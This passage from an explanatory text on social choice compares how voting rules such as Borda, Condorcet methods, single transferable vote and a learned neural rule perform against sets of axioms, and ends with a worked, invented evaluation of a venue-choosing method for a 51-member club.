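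The regress may never stop if the group considers a third rule. Suppose that rule keeps the status quo, Z. Three voters then rank the rules Condorcet, Borda, status quo, and the other two rank them Borda, status quo, Condorcet. These rankings follow the same pattern as the five-voter example, with rules in place of options, so the Condorcet method and the Borda count each select themselves. Another vote on how to hold that vote, with the same three rules, reproduces the disagreement, and so does every vote above it. Whether the regress converges therefore depends on which rules the group considers, which someone must also decide.

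### Scoring many axioms at once

Researchers can avoid relying on one reference rule by checking a method against many axioms. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, did this for elections that choose a committee of fixed size. They used 13 axioms and measured how often each rule broke them:

violation rate = (violations summed over all axioms and profiles) ÷ (number of axioms × number of profiles).

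A Condorcet axiom for committees requires the rule to elect a committee if each of its members beats every outsider by a majority. Several other axioms concern the fair representation of groups.

They also trained neural networks to keep the violation rate low. For each training profile, a program searched every possible committee for the one with the fewest violations, and the network learned to predict that committee. The first column of the table gives the average rates on artificial profiles with seven options and 50 voters. The second gives the same averages recalculated without the Condorcet axiom. The third gives the average rates on 22 real profiles from PrefLib, with all 13 axioms. The single transferable vote is the committee version of instant runoff.

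| | All 13 axioms | Without the Condorcet axiom | Real profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.102 |
| Borda | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Random committee | 0.237 | 0.186 | 0.303 |

Each of the first three rows has the lowest rate in one column. The learned rule has the lowest rate in the first column only because it rarely breaks the Condorcet axiom, which Borda breaks 12.5% of the time. On real profiles, the learned rule's rate is more than three times Borda's, and it also did worse than Borda when there were five and six options. Caiata and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their artificial training profiles and the real ones. This is tuning to the test on a large scale. However, 22 profiles are too few to rank Borda against the single transferable vote.

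Averaging over axioms is itself a way of aggregating, and giving each axiom equal weight is not neutral, because some of the 13 imply others. Three of them are stronger and weaker versions of one requirement for group representation, so a committee that violates the weakest version violates all three, and the average counts the fault three times. Caiata and colleagues identify six axioms that imply the rest under certain assumptions. The learned rule still does better than Borda on those six alone, by about 0.028 to 0.039, so double counting does not explain its lead.

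How the axioms are combined also matters. If each axiom counts as one vote for the rule that breaks it less often, Borda beats the learned rule by six to four, and the other three axioms show no difference to three decimal places. The average favours the learned rule because its few advantages are large. Choosing between the vote and the average repeats the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. An and Du warn more generally that a training objective can carry value judgments its designers never intended.

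Researchers can instead choose axioms to suit a stated purpose. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should consent to, allowing for several or none. They require sufficient support for an option, protection for minorities and the exclusion of options that are clearly worse than another. Voters rank the options and state which ones they find acceptable. Under one of their proposals, a group of s voters out of n can block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them rank more than a share 1 − s/n of the options above it.

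In the five-voter example, the two voters who rank X last can block it if neither accepts it, because they rank two-thirds of the options above X and their threshold is three-fifths. The other three voters cannot block Y, because they rank only one-third of the options above it and their threshold is two-fifths. The standard can therefore rule out X, the Condorcet winner, but not Y, as one would expect of a standard meant to protect minorities.

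Dong and colleagues also found that methods that can violate one of their principles in theory did violate it on all five of their datasets, which included political elections and moral decisions. In the committee experiments, however, Borda almost never violated some of the representation axioms it does not guarantee. Only tests on relevant profiles can show whether a counterexample is a serious problem in practice.

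### An evaluation of an imaginary method

Suppose a researcher invents Method H to help a club of 51 members choose among five venues. Members can demand another vote at the next meeting, so the club wants a venue that no majority would replace. That purpose justifies using the Condorcet winner, whenever one exists, as the standard. Before testing, the researcher writes down this standard and how to treat ties. They develop H on one set of profiles, record how many variants they try, and then test the final version on 1,000 new profiles that resemble the club's past votes.

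They sort the new profiles into three groups before looking at H's choices. With 51 members and complete rankings, no contest can tie, so every profile without a Condorcet winner contains a majority cycle. Suppose also that no profile has a tied Borda winner. The invented results are:

| Group | Profiles | H's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and Condorcet winners coincide | 780 | That option in 764, another in 16 |
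| The two winners differ | 130 | Condorcet winner in 39, Borda winner in 85, neither in 6 |
| Majority cycle, no Condorcet winner | 90 | Borda winner in 63, another option in 27 |

When the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, H picks the Borda winner more than twice as often as the Condorcet winner (middle row). The overall figures make H seem to satisfy both standards about equally well, since its Condorcet efficiency is 88% (803 of 910 profiles) and it agrees with the Borda winner in 91% of profiles (912 of 1,000). The researcher should run the Borda count on the same profiles for comparison. Its Condorcet efficiency would be 86% (780 of 910), so H improves on it only slightly.

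The conflict group must be large enough to support a conclusion. With 130 profiles, the 30% rate at which H picks the Condorcet winner has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A test of 100 profiles would have produced only about 13 conflicts. In that case, the researcher could generate extra conflict profiles, as long as they report separately how common such profiles are in realistic data.

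The cycles have no agreed right answer, so the researcher doesn't include them in an overall success rate, but reports how often H agrees with several fallback rules, such as minimax, Kemeny and Borda, and whether it ever picks a venue that every member ranks below some other venue. That last check would have exposed the method that picked D.

Two further tests change the list of venues. In the removal test, the researcher deletes one venue that H did not choose and runs H again. In the clone test, the researcher inserts a near-copy directly below one venue on every ballot. Any change of winner counts, except a switch between a venue and its copy. Suppose that among the 910 profiles with a Condorcet winner, removal changes H's choice in 70 and cloning changes it in 95. A Condorcet-consistent method would score zero on both tests. The clone result is especially worrying if members nominate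 the venues themselves.

For this club, H is a poor choice. In 107 of the 910 profiles with a Condorcet winner, it picks a venue that a majority would vote to replace. Another club's organiser might draw up the list, collect honest rankings once and want a venue that suits people broadly. The Borda winner is then a reasonable standard, and the 85 Borda choices in the conflict group no longer count as errors. The organiser might also count how many members get their last choice, since avoiding last choices mattered so much to the planners in the Swiss experiment. A third club might meet every month and want each faction to get its favourite venue in proportion to its size. None of these tests would measure that, so the researcher would have to compare a year's venues with the number of members who favour each one.
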